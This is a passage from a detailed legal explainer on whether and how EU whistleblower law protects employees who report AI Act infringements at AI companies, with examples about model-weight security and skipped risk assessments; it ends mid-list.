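# Reporting breaches of the EU AI Act under the Whistleblower Directive

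## What are the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act?

The Whistleblower Directive is a 2019 European Union law that protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws they learn about through their work. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has applied to reports of infringements of the AI Act, so an employee of an AI company who reports one can claim legal protection against dismissal and other reprisals. The Directive protects reports of unlawful conduct and has no separate category for conduct that is lawful but dangerous, so the extent of this protection depends on what the AI Act requires.

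### The Directive

Article 1 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) states the purpose in one sentence: to "enhance the enforcement of Union law and policies in specific areas". Protecting the individual is the means to that end. Regulators mostly cannot see inside a company, employees can, and an employee who expects to lose her job over a report will probably keep quiet. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide for prospective whistleblowers on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, make this case for AI in particular, where regulators work with limited information about a fast-moving technology. As evidence that insiders help enforcement they point to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. (Both have a stake in the matter. Koivula is a fellow at the institute,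 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and Koch founded a support organisation for AI whistleblowers.)

Article 2 lists ten "specific areas", including public procurement, financial services, product safety, nuclear safety, consumer protection and data protection, and an annex names the EU laws that belong to each. The Directive also covers breaches that affect the EU's financial interests and breaches of internal market rules, such as competition law. It therefore covers a report that an employer is poisoning a river in violation of a listed environmental law, but not a report of a reckless practice that none of these laws forbids. National law may still protect someone who reports such a practice, because Article 2 lets member states extend protection to other areas.

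The statistics that member states must send to the European Commission each year serve the same purpose. They cover the number of reports that authorities received, the investigations that followed and, if it has been calculated, the amount of money recovered. Member states only have to submit figures that are available centrally.

Under the Directive's rules on public disclosure, a person may go public without first reporting to an authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The danger must still come from a breach, so this exception does not extend the Directive to information it does not otherwise cover.

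The Directive protects anyone in the private or public sector who acquired the information they report through work. That includes employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, and staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and job applicants who learned the information during recruitment. Relatives, colleagues and people who help with a report are protected too if they could face retaliation for it.

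There are three routes for a report:

- Internal reporting goes to a channel inside the organisation. Companies with 50 or more workers must have one.
- External reporting goes to an authority that the member state has designated for the purpose.
- Public disclosure puts the information in the public domain, and protection for it depends on extra conditions, of which the danger rule above is one.

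People can choose freely between internal and external reporting, though member states must encourage them to try the internal channel first where it would work and carries no risk of retaliation. People who report to an EU body get protection on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. This matters for AI because an EU body enforces the rules on the most capable models.

The Directive's main protection is a ban on retaliation, meaning any act or omission at work that is prompted by a report and causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment to the person who made it. Article 19 gives fifteen examples, including dismissal, demotion, bad references, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. If the dispute reaches a court, the employee has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the report caused the detriment, and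 the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. The employee is protected only if, when she reported, she had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope.

### Directive and regulation

Employees get all of these rights through national law. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own legislation, and the deadline for this one was 17 December 2021. The duty to have internal channels applied to medium-sized companies (50 to 249 workers) up to two years later.

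According to Koivula and Koch, every member state had formally adopted a law to implement the Directive by July 2025. They add that a 2024 European Commission report found that several of these laws needed improvement, including in the range of breaches covered and the measures against retaliation, which are two of the parts a reporting person depends on most.

Unlike a directive, a regulation applies directly and in the same words in every member state, without a national statute to implement it. The AI Act is a regulation, and so is the AI Omnibus, which amended it this summer. The Omnibus is officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and its closing words make it "directly applicable in all Member States".

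A single case can therefore rest on both the AI Act and a national whistleblower law. Suppose an AI company employs people in Dublin and Warsaw. Its duties under the AI Act are the same in both places. But if it fires someone for reporting a breach of those duties, an employee in Dublin relies on the Irish law implementing the Directive, and an employee in Warsaw relies on the Polish one. The outcome may differ where the two laws differ.

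### The AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The next level covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The rules for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

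Besides these four levels, the Act has separate rules for the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. Those rules already apply. If the Act covers a safety question that arises at such a company, the question usually falls under these rules.

The AI Act's rules distinguish between AI systems and models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The Act has no general definition of a model, but it treats a model as a component of a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that includes a trained GPT model along with an interface, filters and tools. OpenAI has duties for both the system and the model.

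A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. Because this definition is loose, the European Commission uses a working test, described in its *General FAQ*. The test is whether training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers, the usual measure of training effort) and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The legal definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which matters a good deal for models that a company runs only internally.

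The duties fall on the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The definition applies wherever the provider is based, so a Californian company that sells access to its model in France is a provider under the Act.

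For the most capable models there is a further class, and with it come further duties. These are the models with systemic risk. The Act's definition of that risk has several parts:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
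- It can spread at scale along the value chain, that is, through the products and services that other firms build on the model.

This definition is hard to apply to a new model with much confidence, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the provider shows otherwise. That is a hundred times the working threshold for a general-purpose model. In a Q&A on its website, as it stood in March 2025, the European Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

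Exceeding the training compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model presents systemic risk. The provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model as presenting systemic risk, regardless of its training compute, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

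The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission. The AI Omnibus confirms that the Commission alone is competent for these models. It also gives the AI Office exclusive charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, such as AI in products covered by their own safety legislation. The AI Office will therefore usually supervise both a frontier company's model and the chatbot built on it. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

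### How the dates fit together

- **October 2019.** The EU adopts the Directive.
- **1 August 2024.** The AI Act enters into force, but almost none of its duties apply yet.
- **2 August 2025.** The duties on providers of general-purpose models start to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives this date for the extra duties on models with systemic risk.
- **2 August 2026.** The rules on models become enforceable, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that morning. On the same day the Directive begins to cover reports of AI Act infringements, by virtue of Article 87 of the Act.

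This left a year in which providers already had duties but staff who reported an infringement could not count on the Directive's protection. When the Commission launched a reporting tool for the AI Office, it made clear that protection against retaliation would not apply automatically to AI Act reports before August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in the law journal eucrim. An employee in that year could still have been protected if the same conduct also broke a law already on the Directive's list, such as a rule on product safety or data protection.

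### Two employees

A security engineer at a company whose model has systemic risk and is on sale in the EU might find that far too many accounts can reach the servers holding the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. People can disagree about what is adequate, but her report would plainly be about something the Act regulates. Koivula and Koch use nearly the same case as their example of a report that an employee could safely make.

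Her colleague thinks management should slow down because each model is more capable than the last and nobody on his team understands the current one well. He may be right, and the harm he fears could be far worse than a theft of weights. But the AI Act does not limit how fast a company develops AI. It does require providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so if he knows that managers dropped a risk assessment to meet a launch date, he has information about a possible infringement and is in much the same position as the engineer. If he has only his judgement that the pace is reckless, his report may not concern a breach of any duty under the Act, and the Directive may not protect him when he makes it.

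## How does the AI Act bring its infringements under the Directive?

Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, provides in one sentence that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. It has no rules of its own on channels, retaliation or evidence, which all come from the Directive.

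According to Recital 172 of the AI Act, whistleblowers who report infringements of the Act "should be protected under the Union law", and the Directive "should therefore apply". Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

Neither text distinguishes serious infringements from trivial ones, or the rules on AI systems from the rules on models. An employee who reports that her company never wrote a model's technical documentation relies on the same sentence as one who reports that the model's weights are badly secured.

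### The missing entry in the Annex

The EU usually brings a new law under the Directive differently, by adding it to the Directive's Annex. Under the Directive's recitals, the EU should consider doing this whenever it adopts a law that whistleblower protection would help to enforce. The EU's consolidated text of the Directive, dated 30 December 2024, lists six amending acts, each of which added an entry to the Annex. They concern crowdfunding, large digital platforms (the Digital Markets Act), crypto-assets, fluorinated greenhouse gases, money laundering and corporate due diligence.

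The AI Act did not add itself to the Whistleblower Directive's Annex, although the due diligence directive of the same date, 13 June 2024, did. It is hard to tell whether this was deliberate. The drafters certainly knew the technique, because the AI Act added itself to the annex of the 2020 directive on collective actions for consumers, one of nine EU laws that its full title lists as amended. The Digital Markets Act had already used both methods for whistleblowers. Its Article 43 is nearly identical to the AI Act's Article 87, and its Article 51 adds an entry to the Whistleblower Directive's Annex.

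The position seems to be the same today. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends three regulations, according to its title, and the Directive is not one of them. Germany's AI statute, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), was published in the federal law gazette in late July 2026, and its list of cited EU laws still gives the due diligence directive as the latest amendment to the Directive.

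For most purposes, it makes no difference that the Directive's Annex does not list the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council adopted both laws and were free to widen the Directive through the AI Act, even though an employer could point out that the Directive defines a breach by reference to its Article 2, which does not mention the AI Act. Article 87 of the AI Act would also have no effect if the Act still had to appear in the Annex, and courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect.

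The Annex does matter where a rule in the Directive refers to it directly. The best example is the 50-worker threshold for internal reporting channels, which Article 8(4) removes for companies that fall under the laws in Parts I.B and II of the Annex. These laws cover finance, money laundering, and some aspects of transport and offshore oil and gas. An investment firm with ten employees may therefore need a channel, while an AI start-up with 40 does not, even if its model is highly capable.

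Adding the AI Act to the Annex might not be enough to require reporting channels in smaller companies. The Digital Markets Act is listed in Part I.J, next to data protection law, and the usual size threshold applies there. Article 8(7) lets member states require channels in smaller companies after a risk assessment, but it mentions risks to the environment and public health "in particular", so a government would have to decide that the risks from AI belong in the same category.

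Employees of the 40-person start-up can still report to an authority with full protection. If one of them just tells the founder, her protection is less certain. Article 6 protects internal reports made in accordance with Article 7, which is about the formal channels that her company does not have to set up.

Article 8(2) of the Directive requires companies above the threshold to let workers report breaches through their existing channel. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, these breaches have included infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. A company whose reporting policy lists only fraud, bribery and data protection therefore needs to update it.

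Some laws in Part II of the Annex have their own reporting rules, which take priority over the Directive's under Article 3(1). The AI Act is not in the Annex, so no special rules displace the Directive's.

### What the Directive covered before August 2026

According to eucrim, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people who used the AI Office's reporting tool in the year before Article 87 applied. Eucrim, like Koivula and Koch, names product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security as areas where the Directive could already protect a report about AI. The protection in each area depended on which laws the Annex lists.

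Part I.C, on product safety, covers the general product safety rules and, through a cross-reference to a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the EU's rules for products such as machinery and toys. If an AI controller makes an industrial robot unsafe in a way that breaks the machinery rules, the Directive covers a report about it. A language model that a company offers over the internet is much harder to bring under these rules.

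The AI Act does not come under the Directive through the same cross-reference, even if it is regarded as a product safety law. The cross-reference covers the laws listed in two annexes of the 2019 regulation. That regulation is not among the nine laws that the AI Act amended, and the AI Act was never added to the annexes.

**Consumer protection.** Part I.I includes the directive on unfair commercial practices and the one on contracts for digital content and services. Suppose a company sells chatbot subscriptions to the public by advertising safety tests it never ran. An employee who reports this is reporting a misleading commercial practice, provided the claim was likely to affect people's decision to buy. This may well have been the most useful of the older routes for staff at frontier companies, since these companies publish many safety claims.

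Part I.J of the Directive's annex includes the General Data Protection Regulation, so it covers a report that a company trained a model on personal data without a legal basis or left users' conversations exposed.

**Network security.** Part I.J also includes the EU's 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems, which a 2022 directive known as NIS-2 has since replaced. These rules apply to certain sectors and digital services, such as cloud computing, so they may or may not cover an AI developer. Before August 2026, the security engineer who finds that too many accounts have access to the model weights would have had to rely on these rules, or on data protection law if the same servers held personal data.

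None of these laws has an equivalent of the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In early 2026, an employee might have learned that managers had dropped a risk assessment to meet a launch date. That could have infringed a binding duty, but in the Commission's view the Directive would not have covered her report.

Some infringements happen before the start date but are reported after it. For example, if an infringement happened in March 2026 and the employee reports it in October, the Directive applies, because Article 87 concerns the reporting of infringements and the provider's duty already existed in March.

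The reverse case is harder. Suppose an employee reported in June 2026 and her company dismissed her for it in September. She can argue that the retaliation took place after Article 87 applied. But Article 6 protects her only if she had reasonable grounds to believe, "at the time of reporting", that her information fell within the Directive's scope, and in June the Commission's public position was that AI Act infringements did not. The employer probably has the better argument on this wording. People who reported before August and still work at the company could avoid the problem by reporting again once Article 87 applies.

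### Did the internal-market clause already cover the AI Act?

Arguably, none of this was necessary, because the Directive covered the AI Act from the start. Article 2(1)(c) covers "breaches relating to the internal market", whether or not the law breached is listed in the Annex. The clause mentions competition, State aid and corporate tax rules, but it introduces competition and State aid with the word "including", so they are examples. The AI Act is a law about the internal market. According to the first recital of the AI Omnibus, one of the Act's aims is to improve how that market functions, and its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for that purpose.

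On this reading, any infringement of the AI Act is a breach relating to the internal market because the Act rests on Article 114. But many of the laws listed in the Annex also rest on Article 114, including much of EU product safety and consumer law. If that legal basis were enough to bring a law in through Article 2(1)(c), the legislature would not have needed to list them. It even added others with the same basis later, including the Digital Markets Act and the regulations on crowdfunding and crypto-assets.

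Article 87 is further evidence that Article 2(1)(c) does not already cover breaches of the AI Act. If it did, Article 87 would have been redundant, and the Commission would have had no reason to tell people that protection started in August 2026. This is not conclusive, because EU laws do contain redundant provisions, as the double method in the Digital Markets Act shows. Still, a court would probably read Article 2(1)(c) as covering the rules that govern the market as such, like those on cartels and subsidies, and leave product rules to the Annex.

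The argument still has some value. The Directive protects people who reasonably but wrongly believe that their information is within its scope, so someone who relied on Article 2(1)(c) before August 2026 might have been protected anyway. That protection became harder to claim after the Commission publicly took the opposite view in November 2025. The clause may also help employees in member states that copied its wording into national law and never added the AI Act.

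### Which national laws include the AI Act?

When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, the member states had not yet integrated the AI Act into their whistleblower laws, and they warned that some might be late. Whether a country needed to do anything depends on how its statute describes the breaches it covers.

Section 2 of Germany's whistleblower law, the *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*, lists the categories of breach that the law covers. It often cites individual statutes, so the legislature has to add each new one. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the AI statute of July 2026 added the AI Act by inserting number 10 in section 2(1), which covers breaches of provisions of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The change took effect on 29 July, four days before Article 87 began to apply.

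The new entry, number 10, is broader than the rest of the statute that created it. The main part of that statute covers the supervision of AI systems and does not regulate general-purpose models, which are the Commission's responsibility, but number 10 refers to the whole AI Act. An employee in Munich who reports that a provider skipped a systemic risk assessment can therefore rely on number 10, even though no German authority enforces the duty to carry out that assessment.

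Lists of this kind need regular updates. Only eight months earlier, Germany had to change another entry in the same section when it implemented NIS-2 (Forum Verlag, *Aktuelle Gesetzesänderungen*, 2025). If parliament forgets an entry or adds it late, employees may be unprotected in the meantime.

Ireland, France and the Netherlands have broader statutes:

- **Ireland.** The Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers a failure to comply with any legal obligation, apart from those in the worker's own contract. A provider's duties under the AI Act are legal obligations, so the Irish law covered them as soon as they applied. This means that an employee in Dublin had protection during the year in which the Directive offered none.
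- **France.** The law known as Sapin II, as amended in 2022, covers violations of EU law without limiting this to the Directive's list. It too covers the AI Act with no amendment.
- **The Netherlands.** The Dutch whistleblower law of 2023 has two parts. The first covers breaches of EU law, but it borrows the Directive's own definition of scope, so it brings back the question of whether Article 2 includes the AI Act. The second covers breaches of any statutory rule if the public interest is at stake, which requires that the wrongdoing is serious, extensive or part of a pattern. A skipped risk assessment for a frontier model would probably qualify. A late piece of paperwork might not.

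(All three also protect some reports about dangers that involve no breach of law.)

Of these four amendments, therefore, only the German one was clearly needed. The position in the other countries with lists is less clear, so an employee there should check the current text of the national statute before she reports.

A national law that covers the AI Act may still implement the rest of the Directive badly. The Commission's July 2024 report criticised some national laws for gaps in the breaches they cover, their conditions for protection, and their measures against retaliation, especially the penalties and the exemptions from liability. The exemptions matter a great deal at an AI company, where an employee can hardly describe a security failure without disclosing confidential information.

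Koivula and Koch report that, as of mid-2025, the Commission had not confirmed that the national laws comply with the Directive. They conclude that some of the Directive's protections may be hard to enforce in some countries.

The Court of Justice has imposed penalties on countries that missed the December 2021 deadline for passing laws to implement the Directive. In April 2024 it ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day without a law. In March 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million, and the Czech Republic, Hungary, Estonia and Luxembourg to pay smaller sums. These judgments provide little evidence of whether the laws those countries eventually passed are any good.

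Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to submit a fuller evaluation by 17 December 2025, assessing the effect of the national laws and considering whether to extend the Directive to further EU acts. The evaluation would have been a natural occasion to propose adding the AI Act to the Annex, but by late July 2026 no amendment of the Directive had followed.

### Can an employee rely on Article 87 if national law was never updated?

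Suppose a private AI company in Warsaw dismisses an employee because she told the AI Office about a missing risk assessment. Poland's 2024 whistleblower law lists the areas it covers, including product safety, data protection, network security and the EU's internal market. Assume this list has not changed since parliament adopted it and has no entry for the AI Act. The company argues that Polish law does not protect her.

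Its case rests on the rule that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. The Court of Justice held this in *Marshall* (1986) and confirmed it in *Faccini Dori* (1994), where an Italian woman had signed up at Milan's central station for an English course and wanted to cancel. A directive gave consumers the right to cancel, but Italy had not implemented it in time, so she could not rely on it against the company.

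The company would say that Article 87 does not get around this rule, because it applies the Directive as it stands. Article 29 of the Directive addresses it to the member states, and Article 19 requires them to "take the necessary measures to prohibit" retaliation. If Article 87 makes that text apply to the AI Act, it obliges the Polish government to act but places no duty on the company.

The company can also cite *Monte Arcosu* (2001), where the Court held that some provisions of regulations need national implementing measures, and that if the member state has discretion over those measures, individuals cannot derive rights from the provisions until the measures are adopted. The Directive leaves member states plenty of discretion, since penalties, compensation and interim relief all depend on national law.

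The employee would first point out that Article 87 is part of a regulation, and that regulations apply directly, including in disputes between private parties. In *Muñoz* (2002) the Court allowed a fruit grower to bring a civil action against a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on how traders label grapes. Article 87 also provides that the Directive "shall apply", without requiring the member states to do anything.

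I think the most important point on either side is her answer to *Monte Arcosu*, which is that Poland has already used its discretion. Its whistleblower law bans retaliation, includes a rule on the burden of proof and provides remedies. Only the AI Act is missing from the list of subjects the law covers, and Article 87 leaves Poland no choice about including it. She is asking the court to apply existing Polish remedies to one more category of report, which is a much smaller step than enforcing a directive that the state has ignored.

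This seems to be the better argument, but its weakness is that it depends on how the judge reads the Polish list. A national court must set aside a national rule that conflicts with a regulation. If the judge sees the list as a limit on protection, she can set that limit aside for the AI Act. If she sees it as the source of the protection, she has nothing to set aside and would have to add an entry that parliament never enacted. Both readings are reasonable. Germany's decision to amend its own list suggests that its legislature did not want to leave the matter to the courts, though it may just have wanted a tidy statute.

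Article 87 has applied for only about two months, and a reference to the Court of Justice usually takes more than a year, so employees will face this uncertainty for some time.

She might not need to win on this point. National courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. The Court set out this duty in *Marleasing* (1990), and it also applies between private parties. The Polish list includes the EU internal market, and a judge could read those words to cover the AI Act even if they do not have that meaning in the Directive itself. The Dutch reference to the Directive's scope would be even easier to read this way, since Article 87 extends that scope. A list of individually named statutes, like Germany's before July, leaves a judge less room for this interpretation. Whatever the wording, a court cannot use this method to impose criminal penalties for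 retaliation that national law does not clearly provide.

Her position would be stronger if her employer were a public body, such as a state research institute, because an employee can rely on a sufficiently clear provision of a directive against the state. It would be stronger too if her report also described a breach of data protection or consumer law, which the Polish list already covers.

If all of this fails, she can try to sue Poland. Since *Francovich* (1991), a member state has to compensate people for losses caused by its failure to implement EU law, if the failure is serious enough. She would have to pay for a second lawsuit, and winning it would not get her job back.

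## What counts as a breach, and how sure must the reporter be?

An employee has to meet the Directive's own conditions even in a country whose whistleblower law plainly covers the AI Act. Article 5 defines the information that people can report, and Article 6 requires her to have reasonable grounds for believing it. She does not have to prove that her company broke the law.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the meaning of either article. Its judgments on the Directive have mostly concerned governments that adopted their laws late. For now the best guides are the wording, the recitals and the Commission's 2024 review of the national laws.

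### Acts, omissions and unlawfulness

Article 5(1) of the EU Whistleblower Directive defines breaches as "acts or omissions" that are unlawful or that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules the Directive covers.

Most of the AI Act's duties on model providers require them to do something, so the typical breach will be an omission, such as an evaluation nobody ran or documentation nobody wrote. Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, reads "omissions" to include negligent ones as well as deliberate ones. An employee can therefore report a risk assessment that never happened because two teams each thought the other was doing it, without having to show that a manager cancelled it. The same organisation notes that the Directive does not explicitly cover waste and inefficiency, although reports about them can be valuable. A safety team that is slow and badly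 run but does what the law requires probably falls into that category.

Conduct can be "unlawful" however minor it is, and whether national law treats it as a crime or an administrative offence. Under Article 11(3), member states may let their authorities close a case if the breach is clearly minor, but the person who reported it remains protected.

### Suspicions and breaches that have not happened yet

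Article 5(2) lets people report "reasonable suspicions" before they have proof. They can also report breaches that are "very likely to occur" and attempts to conceal a breach. The breach can be at another organisation that the reporting person deals with through work, so a tester at an outside evaluation firm can report the AI company that hired the firm.

According to recital 43 of the Whistleblower Directive, people who raise reasonable concerns or suspicions deserve protection even if they have no positive evidence, but people who pass on "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" do not. This distinction matters at a frontier AI company, where one employee rarely sees the whole of a safety process. If a colleague who ran a test tells an employee that managers cut it short, the employee's information is second-hand but comes from someone who would know, so it should count as a reasonable suspicion.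 An office rumour that nobody can trace to a source probably should not.

The same recital excludes information that is already fully public. AI companies publish reports on their models' safety tests. An employee who only points out that a published report omits a test is telling the authorities something they could read for themselves. If she adds that the company ran the missing test and the model failed it, she is reporting new information.

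For future breaches the bar is higher. A 40% chance that the company skipped a required test last month might well be a reasonable suspicion. A 40% chance that it will skip one next month is hardly "very likely". (The Directive sets no percentages, so these figures only show the difference.)

The breach has to be very likely, not the harm. A company that fails to assess a risk the AI Act requires it to assess has committed a breach, even if the risk turns out to be tiny. But if a developer has done everything the Act requires, there is no breach to report, even if an employee believes its model has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Lawyers will find this obvious, but I suspect many safety researchers would not, since they are used to ranking concerns by expected harm.

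The words on concealment are similarly limited to attempts to hide "such breaches", so they do not cover an order to delete an embarrassing but lawful test result. Giving the AI Office false or incomplete information about that result, however, may well be an infringement in its own right.

The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found that several member states had left key elements out of their national laws, such as reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, or attempts at concealment. Where the law omits likely breaches, an employee who reports a planned one may have to persuade a court to read the statute in line with the Directive.

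### The two beliefs

Article 6(1) requires the reporter to have reasonable grounds to believe, when reporting, that the information was true and that it "fell within the scope of this Directive".

Under Recital 32, reporters lose protection if they deliberately and knowingly report false information, but not if they make an honest mistake. The Directive also requires reasonable grounds for believing the information is true, so someone who sincerely believes an accusation but had no basis for it, or ignored an easy way to check it, may not be protected. The test depends on what the reporter knew at the time of the report. If she later learns that she was wrong, she is still protected for the original report, but she should not repeat the accusation.

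The requirement that a suspicion be "true" is sensibly read as meaning that the facts behind it must be true, or at least that the reporter must have good reason to think so. A report that sets out what she saw and what she suspects is therefore easier to defend than one that accuses the company outright. Koivula and Koch similarly advise reporters to stick to facts and name the rule that the company may have broken.

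The reporter's motives are irrelevant under recital 32. She may be angry about a missed promotion, or think that nobody should build such models, and still qualify for protection. The European Commission found that a few national laws appear to take motive into account, which it considers incorrect.

The second belief is about law, and engineers will usually find it harder. Suppose a security engineer reports that too many accounts can reach her company's model weights. She may be wrong about the facts because the access list she read was out of date. If she has the facts right, the AI Office may still decide that the security was adequate. Or the duty may not apply to her company at all, because its model was trained with less compute than she thought and does not count as one with systemic risk.

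Article 6 does not explicitly mention the case in which the engineer has the facts right but misjudges whether they amount to a breach. Recital 43 extends protection to reports of conduct that the reporting person "has reasonable grounds to consider as breaches", and Koivula and Koch also conclude that protection does not depend on whether an investigation confirms a violation. An employer could still argue that she had no "information on breaches" to report, but the argument would be weak. The Directive should protect her in all of these cases if her mistake was reasonable.

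Whether her belief is reasonable depends on her circumstances and the information available to her. A court should not expect an engineer to know the AI Act as well as the company's compliance lawyer does. Her belief is harder to defend if that lawyer has sent her a memo explaining why the security is adequate. It could still be reasonable, but she would need some reason to doubt the memo, such as a fact the lawyer did not know. She should also keep a record of her reasons, because the presumption in her favour at trial concerns why the company dismissed her, not whether her belief was reasonable.

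### Does vague wording help the reporter?

NEIWA (2026), the network of national whistleblowing authorities, told the Commission that people often cannot tell whether a concern falls within the Directive's scope, and that this discourages or delays reports. Its members' remarks include a complaint that the link between Article 2 of the Directive and later EU laws with their own reporting clauses is unclear. The AI Act is one of those later laws. The Whistleblowing International Network argues in *Breaches of national law must be covered* that it makes no sense to protect reports of some breaches and not others, or to expect citizens to know the difference.

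These complaints are mainly about which area of law a concern belongs to. An engineer at an AI company can often settle that by looking up Article 55 of the AI Act, which regulates the security of model weights. It is harder for her to tell whether the company has breached the article, because it requires an "adequate" level of protection without defining the term. Providers must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but even a cursory assessment is an assessment of some kind. A numerical limit, such as allowing no more than 50 people access to the weights, would be easier for her to check.

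In court, the vagueness of these duties mostly helps the reporter. The more readings a duty allows, the more easily she can show that hers was reasonable. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties for only about two months, so there is little enforcement practice that could count against her reading. This advantage will shrink as decisions accumulate.

Vague duties harm her earlier, when she is deciding whether to report. She cannot know how a judge will see the matter in two years, and even if she rightly expects to win a lawsuit, she would be better off keeping her job. Vague duties also make it easy for an employer to describe her report as a professional disagreement. The employer can say that she thought 200 people with access was too many, her manager thought it was fine, and neither was accusing anyone of breaking the law. The best answer to this is a report that connects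 a specific fact to a specific duty and explains why the fact falls short of the duty.

Vagueness probably does reporting persons more harm than good, because it helps people who have already reported but harms everyone who is still considering it.

Employees can reduce the uncertainty by getting advice. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, one of the authorities that Koivula and Koch list, helps people find out, before they report, whether their disclosure would qualify. Koch's organisation offers Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to experts without revealing confidential information. An expert's view that a practice looks inadequate would also be decent evidence that the employee's belief was reasonable.

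Some authorities want a stricter test. The appendix to NEIWA's submission includes a proposal that a report should qualify only if the channel that receives it finds it sufficiently substantiated. The reporter's belief that it was true and within scope would not be enough. Since this would include internal channels, a company could end up deciding whether the person who reported it qualifies for protection. The appendix also includes the opposite proposal, for a clear statement that member states may not add conditions to Article 6. Neither proposal is in the network's main list of recommendations.

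### How far does "object or purpose" stretch?

The second half of the definition of a breach may help people with safety concerns. One purpose of the AI Act, stated in Article 1, is "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". An employee might argue that releasing a dangerous model defeats this purpose, even if the company has complied with every specific duty. If she is right, the Directive covers a good deal of lawful but dangerous conduct.

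The history of the phrase weakens her case. The phrase comes from the EU's rules on abuse of law, and the Directive ties it closely to tax. Article 2(1)(c) covers corporate tax arrangements made to obtain an advantage that "defeats the object or purpose" of tax law. The same provision covers competition law, but without that phrase. *The new directive on whistleblowers protection* (2019), on the Kluwer Tax Blog, explains that the target is tax avoidance that relies on the literal wording of a law while circumventing its purpose.

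An earlier version of the Directive used the term "abuse of law". The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, recorded the term's definition as conduct that does not appear formally unlawful but defeats the purpose of the applicable rules. The final Article 5 drops the term but keeps the definition. Recital 42 still refers to "abusive practices, as defined by the case law of the Court", which is a reason to doubt that dropping the term widened the concept.

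The leading case is *Emsland-Stärke* (2000). A German company exported potato products to Switzerland, collected EU export subsidies, and had the goods driven straight back to Germany. It had met the formal conditions for the subsidies. The Court held that there is an abuse if the purpose of the rules has not been achieved despite formal compliance, and the company intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. In *Halifax* (2006) the Court applied the same idea to a bank's scheme for recovering VAT, and held that the authorities should treat an abusive transaction as if the abusive part had not taken place.

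This can apply to the AI Act. Suppose a company trains a model to just below the 10^25 threshold and transfers it to a sister company, which trains it for the same length of time. Each company counts only its own computing power and claims that the threshold does not apply. An employee who reports this is describing an artificial arrangement designed to escape a duty, which is very close to *Emsland-Stärke*. A court might instead add the two training runs together, in which case the conduct is unlawful in the ordinary sense. By contrast, a company that stays below the threshold because its engineers found a more efficient training method has not abused the rules, even if its model is just as dangerous.

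Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to "infringements" of the Act, and an employer could also argue that conduct that complies with the Act's wording is not an infringement. But Article 87 applies the Directive's definitions too. And under *Halifax* the sister companies would have had the duties all along, so ignoring those duties was an infringement anyway.

Reading the phrase as a general safety clause is much harder, for several reasons:

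- Article 5 refers to the purpose of "the rules". This suggests that she has to start from a particular rule that the company is evading, and not from the aims of the whole Act.
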